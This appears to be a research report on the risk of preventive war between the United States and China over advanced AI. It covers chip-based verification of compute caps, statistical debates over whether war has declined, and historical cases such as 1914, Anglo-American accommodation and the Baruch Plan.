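A government's promises may not be enough when private companies build the most capable AI. Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind as a sign of American state power. A rival that thinks this way would probably want any restraint to bind the companies too.

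### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure of the danger. Patell and Guest say rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy them.

Suppose a government would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance of losing its independence. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American diplomats have to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 30%. Suppose it instead sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 60% chance that the United States will get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 36%, and the government will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of misuse is below about 83%. Weak measures could be enough to persuade it of that, though they would not work in the first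 case.

Restraint may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years mainly needs to believe it will be safe until then.

The same reasoning shows how reassurance could fail. If AI improves quickly and the United States keeps its lead, the first two doubts will shrink and reassurance will depend more on American promises, so it would be wise to put the more demanding measures in place before then. The policy also doesn't address American fears of China, and Patell and Guest leave open how China could make similar commitments.

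### Checks built into AI chips

AI chips could do some of the monitoring themselves, which might show a rival whether a country was complying without revealing much else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit with each powerful AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

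If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power either could use to train a model, each could check that the other's chips had stayed below the cap without seeing the model, its training data or its purpose. The guarantee processors could also enforce the cap, so neither country would have to wait for evidence of cheating and then decide how to respond.

Patell and Guest note that such devices could preserve a balance of power even if one country would otherwise pull far ahead. For example, a cap could let the leader advance only when its rival was close behind. By slowing the leader, a cap could also remove the reason for a preventive war. In the earlier example, a sudden decline led to war, but the same decline spread over ten years did not.

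The terms would be hard to negotiate. A country in the lead that expected to win would resist giving up its advantage, and a country behind it would reject a rule that kept it there permanently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar explanation for why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The countries would also have to revise the cap often as algorithms improved.

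Several of the parts needed for verification devices already exist. Manufacturers sell security chips and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer designs that outsiders can examine. According to Aarne and Petrie, engineers could adapt existing software and chip designs fairly easily, but the enclosure may need a new design because physical defences are harder to verify than software. Commercial products are often not secure enough for rivals to rely on them for their safety. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still called the technology for verifying claims about AI "relatively nascent" and cited an estimate that these devices could take several years to develop.

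Each country would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this to two encryption standards. One solution is for each side to supply its own guarantee processor and for the device to work only when the two processors agree. Other countries could then trust it too, unless the two suppliers conspired. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they think would be bearable.

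### How a country might cheat

A determined government could tamper with the devices, corrupt their production or secretly stockpile ordinary chips. To make this harder, Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each bloc in the factories, keeping a register of AI chips and data centres, and running random tests. National intelligence agencies would look for whatever the inspectors missed.

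If inspectors test a fraction p of the finished devices, and the tests always recognize a compromised device, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Testing one device in a thousand gives a 0.1% chance of finding a single compromised device, a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000, and more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of 5,000.

Random testing is quite good at preventing the secret training of a powerful new model, because that would take many chips. It is much worse at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to copy a finished model out of the protected system. The thief could then run it on ordinary chips. Improving a model after training might also take only a few chips, which random testing could miss.

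Countries already own large numbers of ordinary chips, and an agreement would have to account for these too. According to Patell and Guest, proving that no secret data centre exists might require a rival to track much of a country's computing power. Guarantee processors could protect the secrets inside a declared data centre, but they can't show that every data centre has been declared. Checking that would still require intrusive monitoring.

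### When openness could cause an attack

Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that transparency may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. For example, a complete list of data centres would help a rival to verify a treaty, but it would also help that rival to choose targets.

Inspection could also confirm a rival's fears. In one version of the earlier example, where a government loses 4 by going to war, it attacks if it thinks the chance of a sudden decline in its power is above 44%. A government that puts the chance at 20% stays at peace without inspection. If that estimate is accurate, a perfect inspection has an 80% chance of reassuring it and a 20% chance of causing a war. A government that starts at 60% would attack without inspection, so the same inspection lowers the risk of war from 100% to 60%. Inspection therefore helps most with governments that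 are already alarmed, and it can make war more likely with those that are not.

This is a serious objection to disclosing AI capabilities without also limiting them. It is much weaker against an agreement that restrains the leader, because inspectors would then usually find that the feared shift in power was not happening. Rivals would do better to agree on a limit first and then disclose only what is needed to verify it. This is the main advantage of a chip that reports whether its owner broke a rule without revealing the owner's other capabilities.

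A policy meant to reassure a rival can also alarm it. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret or autonomous weapons might suggest that the United States had made a breakthrough. They think changes to the secret programmes would probably still be worthwhile, because such rules are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### What states could do without an agreement

If talks fail, the United States could fall back on resilience. Under AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, it would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It could start at once, without new verification technology.

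Mazarr wants much stronger cybersecurity, protection for power and water systems, disaster recovery plans, and practice in running essential services when parts of them have failed. He also wants countries to keep many different ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

Some of these preparations could hinder later agreements. Mazarr's plan includes hiding parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, but a rival that knew some data centres were hidden would have good reason to doubt any treaty limiting data centres. Backup power, stronger buildings and spare capacity would protect the industry without creating this problem. Weapons designed to counter a rival's AI could also look like preparations for an attack.

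## What the statistics of war show

The examples so far used invented figures for the annual risk of a large war, such as 0.5% and 3%. Two centuries of records allow a rough estimate of the real figure. They also help test whether the conditions that worry theorists, such as sudden shifts in power, have tended to come before wars.

### How many conflicts there are

Most statistical work on war uses one of two datasets. The Correlates of War project lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden covers every year since 1946 and has a threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year, so it can include brief border clashes that are too small for the Correlates of War list.

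Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, and only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 has been deadlier. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the deaths.

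*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) analysis of the same data, reports that about 153,000 of the people killed in 2025 died in battles involving states. Most of the others killed that year were civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately, above all in Sudan. Battles involving states killed more people in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

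PRIO's count of eight conflicts between states overstates the number of separate chances for a world war to start. It includes clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, and several of the other entries belong to one regional conflict around Israel and Iran. But India and Pakistan, which also fought in 2025, both have nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. The figures show that governments have become more willing to use force against each other. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a war that kills millions, because wars of that size are too rare for a change to show up in a few years of data.

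### Why a quiet period is weak evidence of peace

Suppose that out of every 100 wars, 90 kill 10,000 people each, nine kill 100,000 each and one kills 10 million. The average war then kills 118,000 people, but the largest one causes 85% of the deaths. If a new war starts every two years, a 60-year period contains 30 wars, and there is a 74% chance that none of them kills 10 million people. Someone who studied only a 60-year period without such a war would find an average of about 18,000 deaths per war and might conclude that war had become far less destructive, even though the odds of a very large war had not changed.

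Real wars follow this pattern, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The chance that a war kills at least x people is then proportional to

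$$x^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. A war ten times as large is then about 30% as likely, however large the first war was. He compares this with a country where people's heights follow a power law. If Americans kept their present average height, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

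Richardson also thought that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset finds that the record fits this too, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. If Richardson was right, the chance of a new war in the next year is the same however long peace has lasted.

### Has war declined?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other despite many provocations. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this peace is part of a decline in nearly every kind of violence. He prefers to measure a war by its deaths relative to world population, which approximates the average person's chance of dying in it. He accepts that the sizes of wars are heavy-tailed and that a war worse than any before remains possible.

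In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether luck could explain the long peace. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, about one every 13 years. He then simulated many alternative histories. In the simplest version, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and drew their sizes at random from the historical record.

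In 62% of these histories, a period of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars. An unchanging world would therefore usually produce a peace like the one after 1945. Clauset calculates that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, that time would have been only a few decades shorter.

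This result does not prove that the risk has stayed the same. The rate of large wars fell by half, and the test cannot distinguish luck from a real improvement. Clauset allows that the risk may have changed, though not dramatically. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he added that a model with information about who fought, where and why might settle the question sooner.

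Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb are more skeptical that war has declined. Their study, also a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), covers about two thousand years and concentrates on conflicts with more than 50,000 victims. They find no downward trend and no sign that the time since the last such conflict affects when the next one comes. They also argue that the average of past wars underestimates the danger, since the worst possible wars are probably missing from the record. Cirillo writes in *Forecasting* (2020) that a relative peace of a few decades "means nothing statistically". Conflicts this large are so rare that a few decades of peace are weak evidence of a decline, but for the same reason the method could hardly detect an improvement since 1945 if there had been one.

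In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after the end of the Second World War. He could not reject the hypothesis that war sizes in both periods follow the same power law.

In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen do find a change. They analyse the same 95 wars as Clauset but model the sizes of all of them, instead of concentrating on the largest. They also estimate the date of the change from the data, and the most likely date is 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

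These choices help explain why they disagree with Clauset. Including smaller wars gives a test more evidence, and dividing the record at 1950 can put the Korean War, one of the largest on the list, in the earlier, more violent period. The exact date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis from the same group, reported in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put it in the 1960s.

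*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) looked for changes in the size of wars, allowing for any number of changes and including civil wars. It found changes at about 1910 and 1950, and further ones in the 1830s and in 1994. On this evidence, the 40 years around the two world wars were unusually bloody, and 1950 may mark a return to a more normal level. The method uses the order in which wars began but not the time between them, so it can't detect changes in how often wars start.

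### Better data on smaller wars

Data quality may matter as much as the choice of test. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel criticize the Correlates of War list for including a war from the 19th or early 20th century only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European empires were conquering much of both. It also starts after the Napoleonic Wars. Both omissions make the 19th century look too peaceful, which hides a later decline in war.

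Project Mars, a newer collection, has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and does not require both sides to be states. About 1.34 wars a year began up to 1950. At that rate, 82 should have begun in the following 61 years, but only 49 did. The chance of so few at an unchanged rate is below 0.01%. The median number of soldiers killed in the collection's wars is 4,178. For wars above that median, the earlier rate predicts about 40, but 28 began. The chance of so few is about 3%.

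The evidence weakens as the wars get larger. Only 14 wars in the collection killed more than 100,000 soldiers, and four of them began after 1950. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars above the median size, their test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a real slowdown of 30%. They also estimate that the evidence of a decline in the largest quarter of wars would no longer be statistically significant if there were four more wars of that size in the 20 years after 2011. The war in Ukraine is almost certainly one, and the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region is probably another.

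The table sets out what each test could find.

| Study | What it compares | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | The number of large wars since 1940 with simulated histories | A moderate fall in the risk of large wars |
| Cirillo and Taleb | The sizes and timing of very large conflicts over two millennia | Any change in recent decades |
| Braumoeller | The sizes of wars before and after the end of the Second World War | A change in how often wars begin |
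| Nygård and colleagues | The sizes of wars on either side of a date chosen by the data | A change in how often wars begin |
| Fagan and colleagues | The sizes of successive wars, with any number of changes | A change in how often wars begin |
| Spagat and colleagues | The rate of new wars before and after 1950 | A moderate slowdown among the largest wars |

Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Dividing deaths by world population makes the decline look much clearer, and Spagat and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a homicide rate. Clauset objects that population has grown so quickly that the division nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed. Better military medicine also lowers the death count, because soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Adjusting for population and medicine matters more for judging how dangerous life has become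 than for estimating the annual risk that a large war begins.

Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody has shown the same for the very largest wars, which matter most here.

### An estimate of the annual risk

Clauset's figures give a starting point. The Correlates of War list has 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths in 181 years. Under his power law, about 7% of such wars go on to kill a million soldiers. The annual chance that a war of that size begins is therefore

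$$\frac{51}{181}\times\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{7{,}061}\right)^{-0.53}\approx 2\%$$

The ten-year risk is about 18%. Uncertainty in α alone gives an annual risk of 1.4% to 2.9%. If the largest wars have become about 40% less frequent, as conventional wars in general have, the annual risk falls to 1.2% and the ten-year risk to about 11%. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century, or roughly 0.6% a year.

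These estimates cover all states, including middling powers such as Iran and Iraq, which fought one of the largest wars on the list in the 1980s. Wars between major powers are a subset of these, and none has happened since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea. The table shows how likely the 72 years without one, from 1954 to 2025, would have been at different levels of risk.

| Annual risk of a major-power war | Chance of 72 years without one |
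|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 70% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 2% |

The long peace is good evidence against an annual risk of 5% and fairly good evidence against 3%. It barely distinguishes between annual risks of 0.1% and 1%, which would mean about a 1% or a 10% chance of war over a ten-year interim period. It is also evidence about the average risk over the whole peace, so a few of those years could have been very dangerous.

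### How small wars become large

Large wars usually start much smaller and become large because the fighting escalates. Clauset, Walter and colleagues found this pattern in annual battle deaths from civil and interstate wars between 1946 and 2008, and also found that large wars were not unusually long. In each further year of a war, the annual death toll has about a 10% chance of at least doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold.

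Very large civil wars tend to calm down, perhaps because the rebels or the country run out of people and money. Wars between states showed no such tendency. A government can raise taxes, conscript more soldiers and call on allies, so a war that has already killed 100,000 people may be as likely to intensify as to subside. The evidence on this is thin. The data include only 22 interstate conflicts, so Clauset and colleagues had to use the escalation pattern of civil wars to simulate wars between states. The resulting model comes close to reproducing the actual sizes of wars since 1823.

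Wars show no tendency to wind down, even after fighting has made clear which side is stronger. Like the decades-long wars Powell discusses, this is hard to explain if wars start because states misjudge each other's strength. Clauset and colleagues suggest that it may point to commitment problems. Governments therefore also cannot safely assume that a limited war over Taiwan, or a limited strike on a data centre, would stay limited.

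### Testing the conditions for war

Political scientists usually study which conditions make war more likely by comparing pairs of states year by year. They record whether each pair fought and use regression to estimate how much a condition, such as trade, changes the odds. The resulting datasets have hundreds of thousands of observations but very few wars, and a single world war can account for dozens of the pairs that fought.

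**Expected shifts in power.** The theory of preventive war is hard to test partly because leaders act on the shift in power they expect, not the one that later happens. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) estimated the changes in military strength that governments could have foreseen and found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This supports the theory, but the finding depends on a good measure of strength. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) showed that the usual measure, a ratio of the two sides' material resources, is barely better than guessing at predicting who wins a military dispute.

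Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) gives a reason the data might mislead even if shifts in power were measured perfectly. Most large, fast shifts come from a deliberate investment, such as a weapons programme. In the paper's formal model, a state that can see its rival's programme deters the rival from pursuing it by threatening to attack, so neither the shift nor the war happens. War becomes possible when the programme is hard to observe, and the attacker may then strike a state that has no programme at all. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Advanced AI is very hard for rivals to inspect, so it would fit the case in which war is possible.

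**Nuclear weapons on both sides.** *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war than other pairs, though more likely to have lesser clashes. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) pointed out that this estimate implied an implausible 2.7 million-fold reduction in the risk of war. The data contained no war between two nuclear powers, and ordinary regression then pushes the estimated effect towards infinity. Using a method designed for this problem, Bell and Miller found no significant effect on the risk of war.

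Carlisle Rainey's 2016 paper *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* revisited the dispute and showed that the answer depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions, because there are too few cases to outweigh them. The answer also depends on whether the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil counts as a war. The failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence against deterrence, and the best reasons to believe in deterrence are the enormous destruction a nuclear war would cause and what leaders did in particular crises.

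**Joint democracy.** Democracies have very rarely fought each other, and this is the most robust of the statistical findings. Sceptics suspect that something else explains it, such as wealth, open markets or a common enemy in the Cold War. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the finding. That makes the link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. The finding doesn't apply to relations between the United States and China, since only one of them is a democracy.

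**Trade.** Russett and Oneal argued in *Triangulating Peace* (2001) that countries which trade heavily have fewer military disputes, but most disputes never become wars. Chen later found a similar benefit when a state trades with its potential enemy's allies. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran Chen's model with wars instead of disputes as the outcome and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also cites other work with the same pattern. Wars are so rare that the test might miss a modest benefit, but there is no good statistical basis for relying on trade to prevent a large war.

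**Arms races.** Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race came before 28 of them, and 23 of those 28 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71. But Wallace had divided the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few wars supplied most of his cases of war. When Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most wars followed no such build-up. Cause and effect are also unclear, because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

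Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reports that 55% of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem, since rebels who disarm have no protection if the government breaks its word. Peace talks usually succeeded when an outside power was willing to guarantee the result.

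Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) is closer to the case of rival states because it studies ceasefires after interstate wars. It compares how long they lasted, allowing for how decisive the war was, how deadly it was and how strong the two sides were. Peace lasted longer where there were demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. Werner and Yuen (2005) challenged this in *Making and Keeping Peace*. They found that ceasefires were more likely to collapse if outsiders had pressed the combatants to accept them, and that strong terms did little to prevent this.

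Selection could distort these results either way. Outsiders might prefer easy cases, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are, but peacekeepers tend to go where the danger is greatest, which would make them look less effective. A 2021 review by Walter, Howard and Fortna, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, concludes that the benefits of peacekeeping are large and consistent. Nearly all the evidence comes from civil wars and smaller states, where a stronger outsider can enforce the terms. No state is strong enough to enforce terms between the United States and China.

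### How far the past applies to AI

The world has had only one nuclear era, and it has not ended in a nuclear war. That record is partly a selection effect, because fewer people would be alive to study the statistics if it had. The nuclear era also coincided with the Cold War, the founding of the United Nations and a long period of American dominance, and one case is not enough to separate their effects from those of nuclear weapons.

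There is also no past shift in power as fast as the one some people predict for AI. Researchers fitted their models to countries that rose over years or decades as their factories, populations and armies grew, so applying the results to a change over a few months means extrapolating far beyond the data. The standard index of national strength combines population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and the number of soldiers. A country could therefore gain a large lead in AI while its score barely moved, except through the electricity its data centres used.

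Past studies are more useful for judging which way AI would push each condition than how far.

| Condition | How AI could change it | Likely effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shifts in power | Makes them larger, faster and harder to observe | Higher |
| Nuclear weapons on both sides | Makes leaders doubt that their weapons would survive an attack | Higher if they believe it, even wrongly |
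| Joint democracy | Helps rulers govern without popular support | Higher, but slowly |
| Trade | Lets countries produce more at home, while dependence on Taiwan's chips continues | Unclear |
| Arms races | Gives rivals a new technology to compete over | Perhaps higher |
| Guarantees and monitoring | Makes cheating easier to detect | Lower, if rivals accept the monitoring |

Most of these changes would raise the risk during the interim period, and they could do so without any government choosing them. Better monitoring would lower the risk, but only after rivals had agreed to use it. An annual risk of 1% to 2% for a war with a million battle deaths therefore looks like a starting point to adjust upwards. If AI doubled an annual risk of 2% for ten years, the chance of such a war during that decade would rise from about 18% to 34%.

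## Past shifts in power that ended in war, and those that did not

Statistics can show that wars often follow expected shifts in power, but they can't explain why one frightened government attacked while another waited. Leaders' letters, diaries and meeting minutes sometimes can, because they record what each government expected from its rival and which options it thought it had.

### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

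The political scientist Graham Allison compiled the best-known collection of past power shifts for his book *Destined for War* (2017). The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarizes his 16 cases, all since the late 15th century, of a rising power threatening to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since 1990.

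The 75% rate of war in Allison's cases is not a reliable estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China, because his team did not draw a random sample. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they looked for every contest between a rising and a ruling power that leading historians identify, and they regard the 16 they found as the complete set. But historians write more about rivalries that led to wars, so a country that overtook another without a quarrel might never appear in the books the team consulted. The team also accepts that there is no agreed measure of national power.

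Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, names several peaceful cases that Allison left out. Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has overtaken all five. Counted as separate pairs, these add nine cases without a war and lower the share that ended in war from 75% to 48%. Chan also names wars that Allison left out, including the two Opium Wars that Western powers fought against a declining China and the Spanish-American War of 1898. Adding these three wars raises the share to 54%. A larger economy doesn't always threaten anyone, so Allison could reasonably reject some of these additions. The percentage depends so heavily on what counts as a case that it is a poor guide to the odds of war.

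The labels "rising" and "ruling" can also obscure which state feared the other. Jack Levy, a contributor to *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes two routes to war. A rising state may attack to get what it thinks its new strength entitles it to, although it would usually do better to wait until it is stronger. A declining state may start a preventive war. Allison lists Japan as the rising power in 1941, but Japan behaved like a declining state when it attacked Pearl Harbor, after an American oil embargo had convinced its leaders that they were about to become much weaker.

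### Germany and Russia before 1914

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, and its leaders expected to lose that advantage within three years. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and was expanding its forces. According to the Belfer Center, the Russian army was likely to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. French money was also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilize in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed that Russia would need six weeks, which would leave time to defeat France first.

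Some German leaders favoured a preventive war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told the Kaiser in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In the spring of 1914 he urged the foreign secretary to bring about a war before Russia had finished rearming. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told an aide that July that the future belonged to Russia.

When a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany could have restrained Austria-Hungary, as it had during the Balkan crises of the previous two years. Instead it promised Austria unconditional support against Serbia, which Russia protected. Britain later proposed that Austria stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Bethmann, the German chancellor, did not press the Austrians to consider this until the end of July, when Russia was about to mobilize its whole army.

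Historians disagree about whether this makes the war preventive. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany used the crisis to bid for world power. Chan, following the political scientist Dale Copeland, calls the attack on Russia a preventive war by a stronger state against a rising one. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments. Bethmann said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

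The best evidence that Germany had not long planned a preventive war is that it did not attack in 1905, a much better opportunity, when Russia had just lost a war and was in the middle of a revolution. In July 1914 many German leaders also hoped that Austria could crush Serbia without Russia joining in. Fear of Russia probably made them willing to risk a European war but not determined to start one.

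A bargain over armaments might have eased that fear. Russia proposed a freeze at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when it could not afford an arms race, but Germany helped defeat the proposal. By 1914 Russia was growing stronger and had less reason to offer a freeze. A rising state does not necessarily avoid confrontation until it is strong. Russia took a hard line in diplomacy while it was still rising, which Levy attributes partly to concern for its reputation and its alliances.

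Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* instead attributes the war to German overconfidence. Germany's leaders believed that their railways and industry would let them defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. This is compatible with the preventive explanation, because a state that fears decline also needs a good enough chance of winning now. Germany's war plan seemed to provide that chance, although Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war could be long and exhausting. The commentary predicts that AI will encourage similar hopes of a quick victory, for example by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start.

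### Britain's accommodation of the United States

Around 1900 Britain faced two growing naval powers, the United States and Germany, and treated them very differently. The Belfer Center quotes Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, as writing in 1901 that "I would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it." It also quotes him a year later, when he was convinced that Germany was building its new navy for a war with Britain.

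The United States was the greater long-term challenger to Britain. Its economy was already larger than Britain's, and its navy's tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. The two countries had also come close to a serious conflict in 1895, when the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and a few weeks later the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility.

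Britain gave way to the United States rather than reinforce Canada and its Atlantic fleet or look for allies against the Americans. It yielded on territorial disputes in Canada and Latin America, on fishing rights and on control of the future Panama Canal, and got little in return. The Admiralty also quietly stopped counting the American fleet when it calculated how many battleships Britain needed. In 1904 its senior admiral said that preparing for a war with the United States was a waste of time because Britain was bound to lose.

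Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have kept the United States divided. A preventive war makes sense only if the declining state can still win. By 1900 Britain no longer could, though its position had not collapsed in any single year.

The concessions also posed little danger to Britain, because they gave the United States control of its own region but did little to help it invade. The German fleet was just across the North Sea, and giving way to the Americans left Britain more ships to face it. The United States also wanted a larger share of the existing trading system more than it wanted to overturn that system. Levy uses this to defend power-transition theory, an older body of research under which war is likely only when the rising state is dissatisfied. A shared language and similar political institutions probably helped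 as well, though they had not prevented the crisis of 1895.

Chan calls Britain's concessions to the United States smart appeasement, because Britain later gained American loans, supplies and troops against Germany. The outcome depended on what the other side wanted. Britain also made concessions to Hitler in 1938, and they helped him take the rest of Czechoslovakia the following year.

### The American nuclear monopoly

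From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would try to build them. This is the closest precedent for a country that reaches AGI first and has to decide whether to let a rival catch up.

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that Americans should be willing to start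 a war to compel peace.

President Truman's government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended a general who had said much the same. Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His advisers had practical objections too:

- **The bombs were few.** The United States had nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948.
- **They would not have won the war.** A military study in 1949 estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender.
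- **The Soviet army could have invaded western Europe.** American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947, so they could not have stopped it.

The US government also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month, and the American monopoly was over before Americans knew it was ending.

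In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash rank a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI as more likely than a war to prevent one. The years after 1945 are evidence that even a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history may not be enough to make a government attack. That evidence is weaker for AI because the United States had few bombs at the time. A country that reached AGI might also have to build factories and weapons before it could defeat a rival, but if it could do so within months, its leaders would not face the same military obstacles as Truman, though they might share his moral objection to attacking.

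The Soviet Union was the weaker side, but it neither attacked nor submitted. It kept a large army within reach of western Europe, stole American designs and built its own bomb. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that secrecy failed even at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Ord warns that a leading AI project should therefore not count on a long head start. Such theft would weaken the leader's advantage, but it could also give a rival a reason to wait instead of attacking.

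### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to give up its monopoly by agreement. In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. That June, Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the United Nations with a revised version that added automatic punishment for violators that no country could veto.

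The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would hand over its bombs only after the inspections and controls were working, which would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later, which would have disarmed the United States before it could check whether anyone was cheating.

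Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for its lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). According to Hatz, they describe the years after the war as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. They blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Secrecy made it harder for officials to think the problem through and for the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other. The United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech, which probably hurt the plan's chances.

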